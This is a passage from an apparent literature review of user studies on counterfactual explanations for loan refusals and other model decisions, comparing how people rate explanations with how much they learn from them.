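To test whether language models could replace human raters, Domnich and colleagues trained several in the 2024 study to predict whether the average rating was low, medium or high. On six scenarios left out of training, the best model was right 81% of the time overall, but only 67% for feasibility and 50% for trust, the two ratings most closely tied to satisfaction. Newer models may well do better, but six scenarios would be too few to show it.

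### Small changes as explanations and as plans

People in these studies judged advice for somebody else, but Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, based the advice on each participant's own life. They recruited 362 Japanese workers who wanted a car loan and had no other loans. The participants submitted 16 facts about themselves, including their education, job title, teleworking hours and whether they used LinkedIn, and imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income.

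Two weeks later, they all learned that the lender had refused. Each received five plans, which were the profiles of real people with higher incomes. One plan had as few changes as possible, one was as close as possible to the participant's profile, and the researchers picked the other three at random. The plans changed anywhere from one fact to more than ten. Participants rated each plan from 1 to 7 on whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and on whether they would carry it out to get the loan.

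When participants rated the plans as explanations, their ratings had no significant relationship with the number of changes or the distance. The ratings averaged about 3.3, below the neutral point of 4. Some participants didn't believe that a tiny difference could be why they were denied the loan. One person wrote "That's it?" after being told that a university degree instead of junior college would have been enough. Others accepted long lists of changes because the lists made them feel inadequate.

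Distance did affect willingness to act, which was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off. One participant wrote, "If it was just working hours, I'd do it in a heartbeat." Another, faced with 11 changes, didn't want to change so much just to apply for a loan. Average willingness was only about 2.6, between "no" and "slightly no".

The result about explanations has a serious weakness, because the explanations were wrong. Everyone failed because the imaginary lender refused any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income. Tominaga and colleagues left income out of the profiles so that it wouldn't dominate the plans, and they never told participants the rule. One participant, whose only suggested change was to telework two to four hours a day instead of up to two, replied "Almost same" and justifiably gave the explanation the lowest rating. Another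 gave the highest rating to a plan with ten changes, including promotion from employee to company president. Distance might matter more, or differently, for explanations that contain the real reason.

This problem affects the result about willingness less, but it still matters because people have little reason to carry out a plan they don't believe in. The result may also include ratings of plans that people couldn't carry out. Tominaga and colleagues removed ratings where participants said a change was impossible for them, but these were only 72 of 1,810. That is surprisingly few, given that many plans changed ten or more facts, and the question ("Is it impossible for you to implement each change item…?") is easy to answer the wrong way round.

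Two of the researchers have since worked on relevance. In *Evaluation Functions of Algorithmic Recourse Incorporating Feature Selection*, Ito, Tominaga and Kurashima (2025) propose a new search objective that accounts for how relevant each feature is to the decision.

### Personal weights

Choosing between two options is closer to what a refused applicant would do with a set. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 online workers saw 20 pairs of options for getting an imaginary loan. The options could change income, credit score, type of employment, education and the loan amount. In every pair, one option had the smaller raw distance and the other had the smaller weighted distance, which counts a change more if the feature is hard to change. The researchers set these weights themselves.

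People chose the option with the smaller raw distance about 64% of the time and the one with fewer changes about 69% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues present these figures as a failure of the usual measures, but both are above the 50% expected from guessing. Raw distance was a mediocre guide to people's choices, but it was better than the researchers' own weights, which reflect the experts' idea of what is difficult and matched people's choices only 36% of the time.

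Participants' comments suggest why. One participant would rather move from a private to a government job than borrow less, a preference the weights did not reflect. Another ranked credit score as the second-easiest feature to change and a third ranked it as the hardest, so no single set of weights could suit both.

The main study therefore estimated separate weights for each person. It had 41 participants, recruited through student mailing lists at a US university, personal contacts and social media, and each did two interviews of about an hour. In the first, they chose between 25 pairs of options. Choudhury and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature a strength and uses the strengths to predict choices. If changing the loan amount has strength a and changing income has strength b, the chance that the person prefers to change the loan amount is

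e^a / (e^a + e^b)

The chance is 50% if the strengths are equal and 73% if a's strength is higher by 1. Features the person prefers to change get low weights in the distance, and features they avoid changing get high weights.

This approach comes from *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2024), which also proves that ranking the features by difficulty isn't always enough to tell which combination of changes someone would prefer. Suppose two people both find it easiest to borrow less, then to save more, then to earn more, and hardest to buy a home. The difficulties are 1, 3, 4 and 5 for the first person, and 1, 2, 3 and 8 for the second. The first would rather borrow less and buy a home (a total of 6) than save more and earn more (7). The second would strongly prefer to save more and earn more (5 against 9).

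In the second interview, participants chose between an option with a small raw distance and one that fitted their own weights. They chose the one that fitted their weights 80.2% of the time. Of the 41 people, 31 did so in at least 70% of their choices, and only two chose the small-distance option more than half the time.

People thus chose the option that was closer by raw distance 64% of the time in the pilot and about 20% of the time in the main study. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that people changed their minds about distance, because raw distance was compared with poor weights in the pilot and good ones in the main study. Both tests used only pairs on which the two measures disagreed, so neither figure shows how often people prefer the closer of two ordinary options.

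Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, add some support for this way of estimating difficulty. Of the several methods they compared, those based on the Bradley–Terry model did best, but only when language models supplied many extra comparisons. Collecting enough comparisons from real applicants could be hard, since even 25 took most of an hour.

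### Personal limits and the two-stage model

Participants in the pilot had sometimes chosen an option only because the other was too demanding. In the second interview, Choudhury and colleagues looked for the point at which a change became too demanding. If a participant chose to raise a monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500, the interviewer raised the target to $6,000, then $6,500 and so on, until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both. One participant refused any credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another could not see their income rising by more than 20% without a new job.

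Participants chose round numbers, such as an income of $5,500 instead of $5,257.29, about half the time, although the researchers had also expected people to prefer them. One participant explained that they "prefer better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers".

From these results, Choudhury and colleagues built a model of how people choose. In the model, a person first rejects every option that exceeds one of their limits, then takes the remaining option with the smallest weighted distance. The table applies the model to the three options in Set B for the invented lender's applicant. Raw distance is the change divided by the feature's range, using the ranges from the Gower example. The limits and weights are also invented.

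| Option | Applicant's limit | Raw distance | Weight | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $60,000 | At most $50,000 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Loan of $4,000 | At least $3,000 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Savings of $6,000 | At most $8,000 | 0.08 | 6 | 0.48 |

Raw distance alone ranks more savings first, and weighted distance alone ranks the higher income first. The first stage removes the higher income because this applicant can't earn more than $50,000, and the second stage then selects the smaller loan.

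The interviews about limits covered 369 scenarios, but the participant found both options acceptable in only 32 of them. The model correctly predicted the choice in 27 of those 32 (84.4%). The sample is so small that, even if the cases were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The researchers also developed the model from this same study, and they say it needs testing on new data.

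The test covers only the second stage. Choudhury and colleagues inferred which options were acceptable from what participants did in the same scenarios, so they never predicted a rejection in advance. They suggest that a lender could ask applicants for their limits, but people may not be able to state them accurately without an interviewer.

### Where the studies agree

The four groups of researchers asked different people to do different things:

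| Study | People | Whose situation | Options shown at once | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liedeker and colleagues | 167 online participants | A row from a dataset | One | Rate its quality |
| Domnich and colleagues | 196 online participants | An invented person's | One | Rate eight qualities |
| Tominaga and colleagues | 362 Japanese workers | Their own | One, five times | Rate it as an explanation and as a plan |
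| Choudhury and colleagues, main study | 41 US residents | An invented applicant's | Two | Choose one |

Small changes seem to appeal to people who are deciding what to do, even though distance is a crude guide. People in the Japanese study were most willing to carry out plans with few and small changes, contrary to Choudhury and colleagues, who write that people rated those plans poorly. Similarly, people in the US pilot chose closer and sparser options more often than chance.

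Personal limits could also explain why willingness in the Japanese study fell and then levelled off. As plans grow, they exceed more people's limits, so average willingness falls. Once a plan is beyond nearly everyone's limit, making it bigger has no further effect. Tominaga and colleagues found large differences between individuals but didn't measure their limits, so this is only a possible explanation.

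Distance is less useful for predicting whether people find an explanation convincing. The Japanese participants' ratings were unrelated to distance, and in the study by Liedeker and colleagues the relationship depended on the dataset. Perhaps people judge whether the change is a believable reason, which would fit the strong link between trust and satisfaction in CounterEval. Choudhury and colleagues' participants did not have to judge this, because the scenarios told them that either option would get the loan.

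### Saying yes to a plan

All the loans in these studies were imaginary. Participants didn't have to save $4,000 if they said yes or go without a car if they said no, so their answers could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Tominaga and colleagues came closest to real life by using people's own profiles, but they didn't check whether anyone later changed anything. In the US study, people imagined an applicant's finances, so the limits they gave may mix that applicant's circumstances with their own.

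A high rating also doesn't show that an explanation is true, as the participant who fully accepted the promotion to president illustrates. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) warn that satisfaction and self-reported understanding may not reflect how well an explanation works, partly because people overestimate how well they understand complicated causes. Testing whether people can predict a model's decisions avoids that problem.

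None of the four studies asked people to judge a whole set. The Japanese participants saw five plans but rated them separately, and the researchers didn't examine whether a more varied set of plans was more likely to include an acceptable one. The US participants compared two options, so we know which one they preferred but not whether a third would have helped.

Personal limits are still an indirect reason to vary the options. In 337 of the 369 scenarios about limits, participants found at most one of the two options acceptable. The applicant in the table, who can't earn more than $50,000, would reject all three pay rises in Set A but could still choose between a smaller loan and more savings in Set B. Researchers would have to give people sets that differ in variety and count how many find something they would do to learn how often variety helps.

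## Whether counterfactuals help people understand or predict a model

To find out whether people have learned anything from an explanation, researchers have to give them a task with right and wrong answers.

In the usual experiment, people see a series of decisions with explanations, then predict the model's decisions on new cases or try to get good results from a simulated system. With the invented lender, they might read counterfactuals such as "with an income of $60,000, this applicant would have got the loan", then say which of 40 new applicants the lender would approve. A comparison group sees the same decisions with no explanation or a different kind, because people can learn a lot from the decisions alone. Mothilal and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated reader, but real people, unlike software, forget, get bored and have expectations of their own.

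### Closest or plausible counterfactuals in a game about aliens

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether people learn more from plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones. They expected the plausible ones to help more, because people might learn what the data look like by repeatedly seeing typical rows.

Their participants played an online game in which they fed a pack of ten aliens, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree predicted the growth rate from the diet, and the pack grew or shrank accordingly. The hidden rule was that more of plant 2 helped, but only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. There were 12 rounds, and after every two rounds the players saw their last two diets, each with a counterfactual diet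 that would have worked better. One group got the closest such diet. The other got only diets from the model's training data, which counted as plausible in this study.

The researchers recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 74 after excluding those who failed checks for careless play or answers. Of the 74, 40 were in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

The closest group did better only towards the end, leading by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.10 in round 12. Averaged over all the rounds, the groups didn't differ significantly (p = 0.112), but they did differ significantly in how they improved (p = 0.017). After correcting for testing 12 rounds separately, the round 12 difference is still significant but the round 11 difference isn't.

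The better players could not describe the rule any better. When asked which of the five plants mattered, the closest group classified an average of 2.9 correctly and the plausible group 3.2, where guessing would give 2.5. The groups also didn't differ in how helpful or usable they found the feedback. Their average helpfulness ratings, for example, were 3.7 and 3.6 out of 5.

Closer counterfactuals may help because they can change fewer things at once. Suppose a player feeds the aliens only three leaves of plant 2. The closest counterfactual might add a single leaf of plant 4, which points directly to the rule. If that exact diet isn't in the training data, the plausible counterfactual has to be a different one, perhaps with extra leaves of plants 1 and 3 as well, and the player can't tell which of the three changes made the difference. Kuhl and colleagues also suggest that larger differences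 may be harder to process, and that narrowly missing a better result may motivate people to improve.

This is a problem for anyone who requires every counterfactual to be plausible. Keeping to real rows usually means more and larger changes, and here that seems to have made the model harder to learn without making people like the feedback any more.

The main reply is that players don't know what aliens normally eat, so plausibility had little chance to help. A loan applicant would notice that a 22-year-old with a doctorate is unusual, but no diet looks odd to a new player. Kuhl and colleagues make this point themselves, and the way they built the data strengthens it. The full dataset contained every combination of leaves, but they trained the model on a sample covering at most a third of them so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. A diet was "implausible" only because it wasn't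 in the sample, whereas combinations are often missing from real tables because they are impossible or very rare.

The experiment also used about the strictest possible definition of plausibility, since each plausible counterfactual had to be an actual row of the data. A method that only requires a point in a dense region would often need smaller changes. So the experiment is decent evidence that close counterfactuals are better for learning how an unfamiliar model works. It provides little evidence about how to advise applicants, who need a combination of feature values they could really reach.

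### Predicting who is over the drink-drive limit

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne used a task people know something about. An imaginary app predicted whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit from five facts: units drunk, body weight, how long the person had been drinking, sex, and whether their stomach was full. The 127 participants first judged 40 cases, seeing the right answer and an explanation after each. They then judged 40 new cases with no help.

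One group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another group read causal explanations ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and the control group read only the outcome.

| Group | Correct answers | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust, summed ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
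| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals improved accuracy over no explanation (p = 0.003), by about two more correct answers out of 40. The paper gives the effect size as 0.22 standard deviations, but its averages and standard deviations imply almost 0.6. Half the drivers were over the limit, so guessing would get about half the answers right, and even the best group didn't do much better than that.

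Counterfactuals made people's predictions more accurate than no explanation did, but didn't make people significantly more satisfied. People were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, though their predictions were not significantly more accurate. A developer comparing these two types of explanation would therefore see a large difference when asking users how satisfied they were, but might see none when testing their predictions.

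People also found categorical features easier. Their accuracy improved from the first 40 cases to the second 40 on questions about sex and stomach fullness, but not on questions about units, weight or duration. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values matters more than the type of feature. The study used 60 durations and 36 weights, but only two values for each categorical feature. A counterfactual that changes an empty stomach to a full one covers the only alternative, but one that changes a weight from 75 kg to 80 kg leaves the prediction for someone who weighs 60 kg uncertain.

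The improvement was much the same in all three groups, including the one that had no explanations, so it does not show that counterfactuals themselves work better for categorical features.

### One counterfactual or 23

Neither of these experiments tested a set. Bove (2023), in *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis written in English, reports one that did. It used the German Credit data, a random forest and DiCE. All the participants read about Swann, a 26-year-old freelance graphic designer whose loan application had failed. They used one of three screens:

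- one counterfactual
- 23 counterfactuals, each changing at most two features
- the same 23 with comparison tools, which rated how feasible each change was and could filter the list, for example to show only the most varied options.

Bove recruited 112 people with little knowledge of AI or finance and analysed the answers of 109. To compare one counterfactual with several, she scored their answers to seven statements about a counterfactual that appeared on all three screens. Participants could agree or disagree with each statement, or say they didn't know.

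| | One | 23 | 23 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 7 | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.00 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Said they were satisfied | 3 people | 11 people | 10 people |

Seeing 23 counterfactuals raised the score by about one answer, or 0.7 standard deviations, and the tools didn't raise it further. Satisfaction rose significantly only when people also had the tools. The conference paper on the experiment, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, reports that several counterfactuals improved both understanding and satisfaction, but the results in the thesis don't support this for satisfaction without the tools. However, groups of this size would miss a true difference as large as the one between 2.1 and 2.5 about two times in three, so there may well be a difference.

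A bigger problem is that the seven statements may not have tested whether people understood the model. One was that the model would have predicted good solvency if the loan had been ten months shorter, and another was about what kind of information the screen provided. People could answer the first from the screen, and neither required them to predict the model's output for a new applicant. The extra counterfactuals probably helped people learn to read a counterfactual, which is useful but isn't the same as understanding the model. Even that gain didn't appear when people explained the refusal in their own words, as 12 or 13 in each group showed full understanding of the counterfactuals.

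Participants' written answers also show how a set of counterfactuals can help or mislead. With one counterfactual, 21 people added their own reasons for the refusal, such as the lack of a stable job. The number fell to 15 with 23 counterfactuals and to 11 with the tools. But 15 of the people who saw 23 counterfactuals thought they could combine changes from different ones. One combined three and concluded that the best course was to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years.

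If the invented lender's applicant mistook the three options in Set B for a list of requirements, they would raise their income to $60,000, cut the loan to $4,000 and save another $4,000. Their score would be 8 when they only need 4. Putting "or" between the options might prevent this, though Bove didn't test it.

Some people also seemed overloaded. Seventeen people with the plain list of 23 called the explanations complex, and one said they were "a bit scattered all over the interface". The tools made it easier to choose. Ten people with the tools picked out the most feasible options, compared with four of those without them.

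### Ranges instead of single values

Besides showing a set of counterfactuals, an explanation can give people more information by using a range for each feature, such as an income between $60,000 and $200,000, instead of a single value.

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared counterfactuals that give single values with ones that give ranges, in a study of 252 people. The participants read about refused loan applications with four features: the applicant's income, the co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the term. Half saw single values and half saw ranges, where the model was certain to approve any application whose values all fell within them. Within each half, some participants saw the explanations as tables, some as sentences and some as number lines.

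For each of 12 refused applications, people answered one question while looking at the explanation. They picked the change most likely to lead to approval, predicted the decision on an altered application, or said which feature of an approved application could change least without losing the approval.

| | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.5 | 18.3 |
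| Confident predictions, out of 4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

This is by far the largest effect in any of these experiments. The layout had no significant effect on understanding, although people shown number lines finished in six minutes on average and people shown sentences took just over eight.

Some of the advantage was inevitable, because people were partly being tested on whether they could look up the answer. Someone who knows that any income from $60,000 to $200,000 is enough can see that $70,000 will do, while someone who knows only that $60,000 is enough has to assume that a higher income never hurts. The range is still useful, because real models break that kind of assumption, like the one that approved an applicant using 66% of their credit but refused them at 55%.

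In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) removed the explanations before testing people. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with help from an AI model's predictions. Some also saw ranges, single-value counterfactuals or feature importance scores, and a control group saw only the predictions.

While the help was on screen, people shown ranges estimated prices significantly better than the control group, and people shown single values didn't. But the two results were close (coefficients of −0.164 and −0.123), and the researchers found no significant difference between the types of explanation, although they call ranges superior. People shown ranges may have done better simply because they stuck closer to the AI, which was usually more accurate than they were. Later they chose to let the AI decide more often than the control group did, at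 least when they could see all the facts about a house.

In between, people had to guess what the AI would predict for new houses without seeing its predictions or any explanations. This was the real test of understanding, and no group did significantly better than another.

Whether people can still see the explanation may account for much of the disagreement between experiments. While they can see it, a more informative explanation helps them a lot. After it was taken away, the gain was small in the drink-driving study and undetectable here. That may not matter to a refused applicant, who can keep the letter and reread it. But an auditor who wants to anticipate how a model treats other people needs an understanding that lasts.

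### How many should people see?

Few experiments vary the number of counterfactuals. In discussing earlier work, both VanNostrand and colleagues (2024) and Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, 2026) describe only Bove's comparison of one counterfactual with several.

Their own experiment addresses the question indirectly. For half an hour, 64 students explored a model to find out which of its features, labelled only with letters, affected the outcome. They could request as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked from a version of DiCE without its reward for diversity. One group used fixed settings, a second used settings that the software changed at random, and a third controlled the settings with sliders.

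| | Fixed | Random | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened plus sets requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Correct answers, out of about 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| "I understand how it works", out of 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

The group with sliders explored twice as much as the group with fixed settings but learned no more, and it was the most frustrated group. But with about 21 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 correct answers or more. Everyone had also already seen many counterfactuals, and going from 300 to 600 could be useless even if going from one to three helps a great deal.

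Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, varied the method rather than the number of counterfactuals. Their analysis included 70 people who played another game about feeding aliens. Players set limits on each plant and could then ask for suggestions from DiCE or from UFCE, a method built around such limits. A control group had no suggestions. The researchers report that UFCE improved performance, understanding, satisfaction and trust. UFCE is Suffian's own method, and players saw only the UFCE candidate closest to their choice. The result fits the earlier finding on close counterfactuals, but doesn't show whether players would have done better with several.

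None of these experiments separates the effect of the number of counterfactuals from the effect of their variety. Bove compared a single counterfactual with a set of 23, which was both larger and more varied. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing people one, three or ten counterfactuals, with similar options in some sets and varied options in others, and then testing everyone on new cases without the explanations. The difference between three and ten is probably smaller than the one Bove found between one and 23. If it were half as large, each group would need about 130 people, more than her whole experiment had.

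### Liking an explanation and learning from it

| Study | Task | People | Comparison | Objective result | Subjective result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhl and colleagues | Feed aliens | 74 | Closest or plausible | Closest better by the end | No difference |
| *Features of Explainability* | Predict who is over the limit | 127 | Counterfactual, causal or none | Counterfactual better than none | Counterfactual better than causal |
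| Bove | Judge statements about a refused loan | 109 | One, 23, or 23 with tools | Both sets of 23 better than one | Only 23 with tools better than one |
| VanNostrand and colleagues | Answer questions about refused loans | 252 | Single values or ranges | Ranges much better | Ranges better |
| Röber and colleagues | Estimate prices and predict the AI | 236 | Ranges, single values, importance scores or none | Ranges helped with prices, nothing helped predict the AI | No ratings, but more reliance on the AI with ranges |
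| Kölmel and colleagues | Find which features matter | 64 | Fixed, random or user-chosen settings | No difference | Fixed felt best understood, satisfaction equal |
| Suffian and colleagues | Feed an alien | 70 | UFCE, DiCE or none | UFCE better | UFCE better |

Opinions and performance improved together when one explanation was plainly more informative, as with ranges. VanNostrand and colleagues also found that people who felt they understood more, and answered more confidently, tended to score higher. But self-rated understanding and confidence together explained only 24% of the variation in scores. Part of that 24% must come from the ranges, because they raised understanding, confidence and scores, and the calculation did not account for them.

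When the difference between explanations was subtler, people's opinions were a poor guide to how much they had learned. Players couldn't tell that the closest counterfactuals were teaching them more. The students who had explored least felt they understood the model best, perhaps because they had run into fewer puzzling results, but they did no better than the others. Choosing a method by its ratings could therefore mean rejecting one that teaches people more, as would have happened in the alien game if players had rated the plausible counterfactuals slightly higher.

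People who feel they understand a model may trust it when they shouldn't. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules, which explain why the app gave one recommendation instead of another, said they understood the app better than people who saw no explanation did. They were no better at predicting its recommendations, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.
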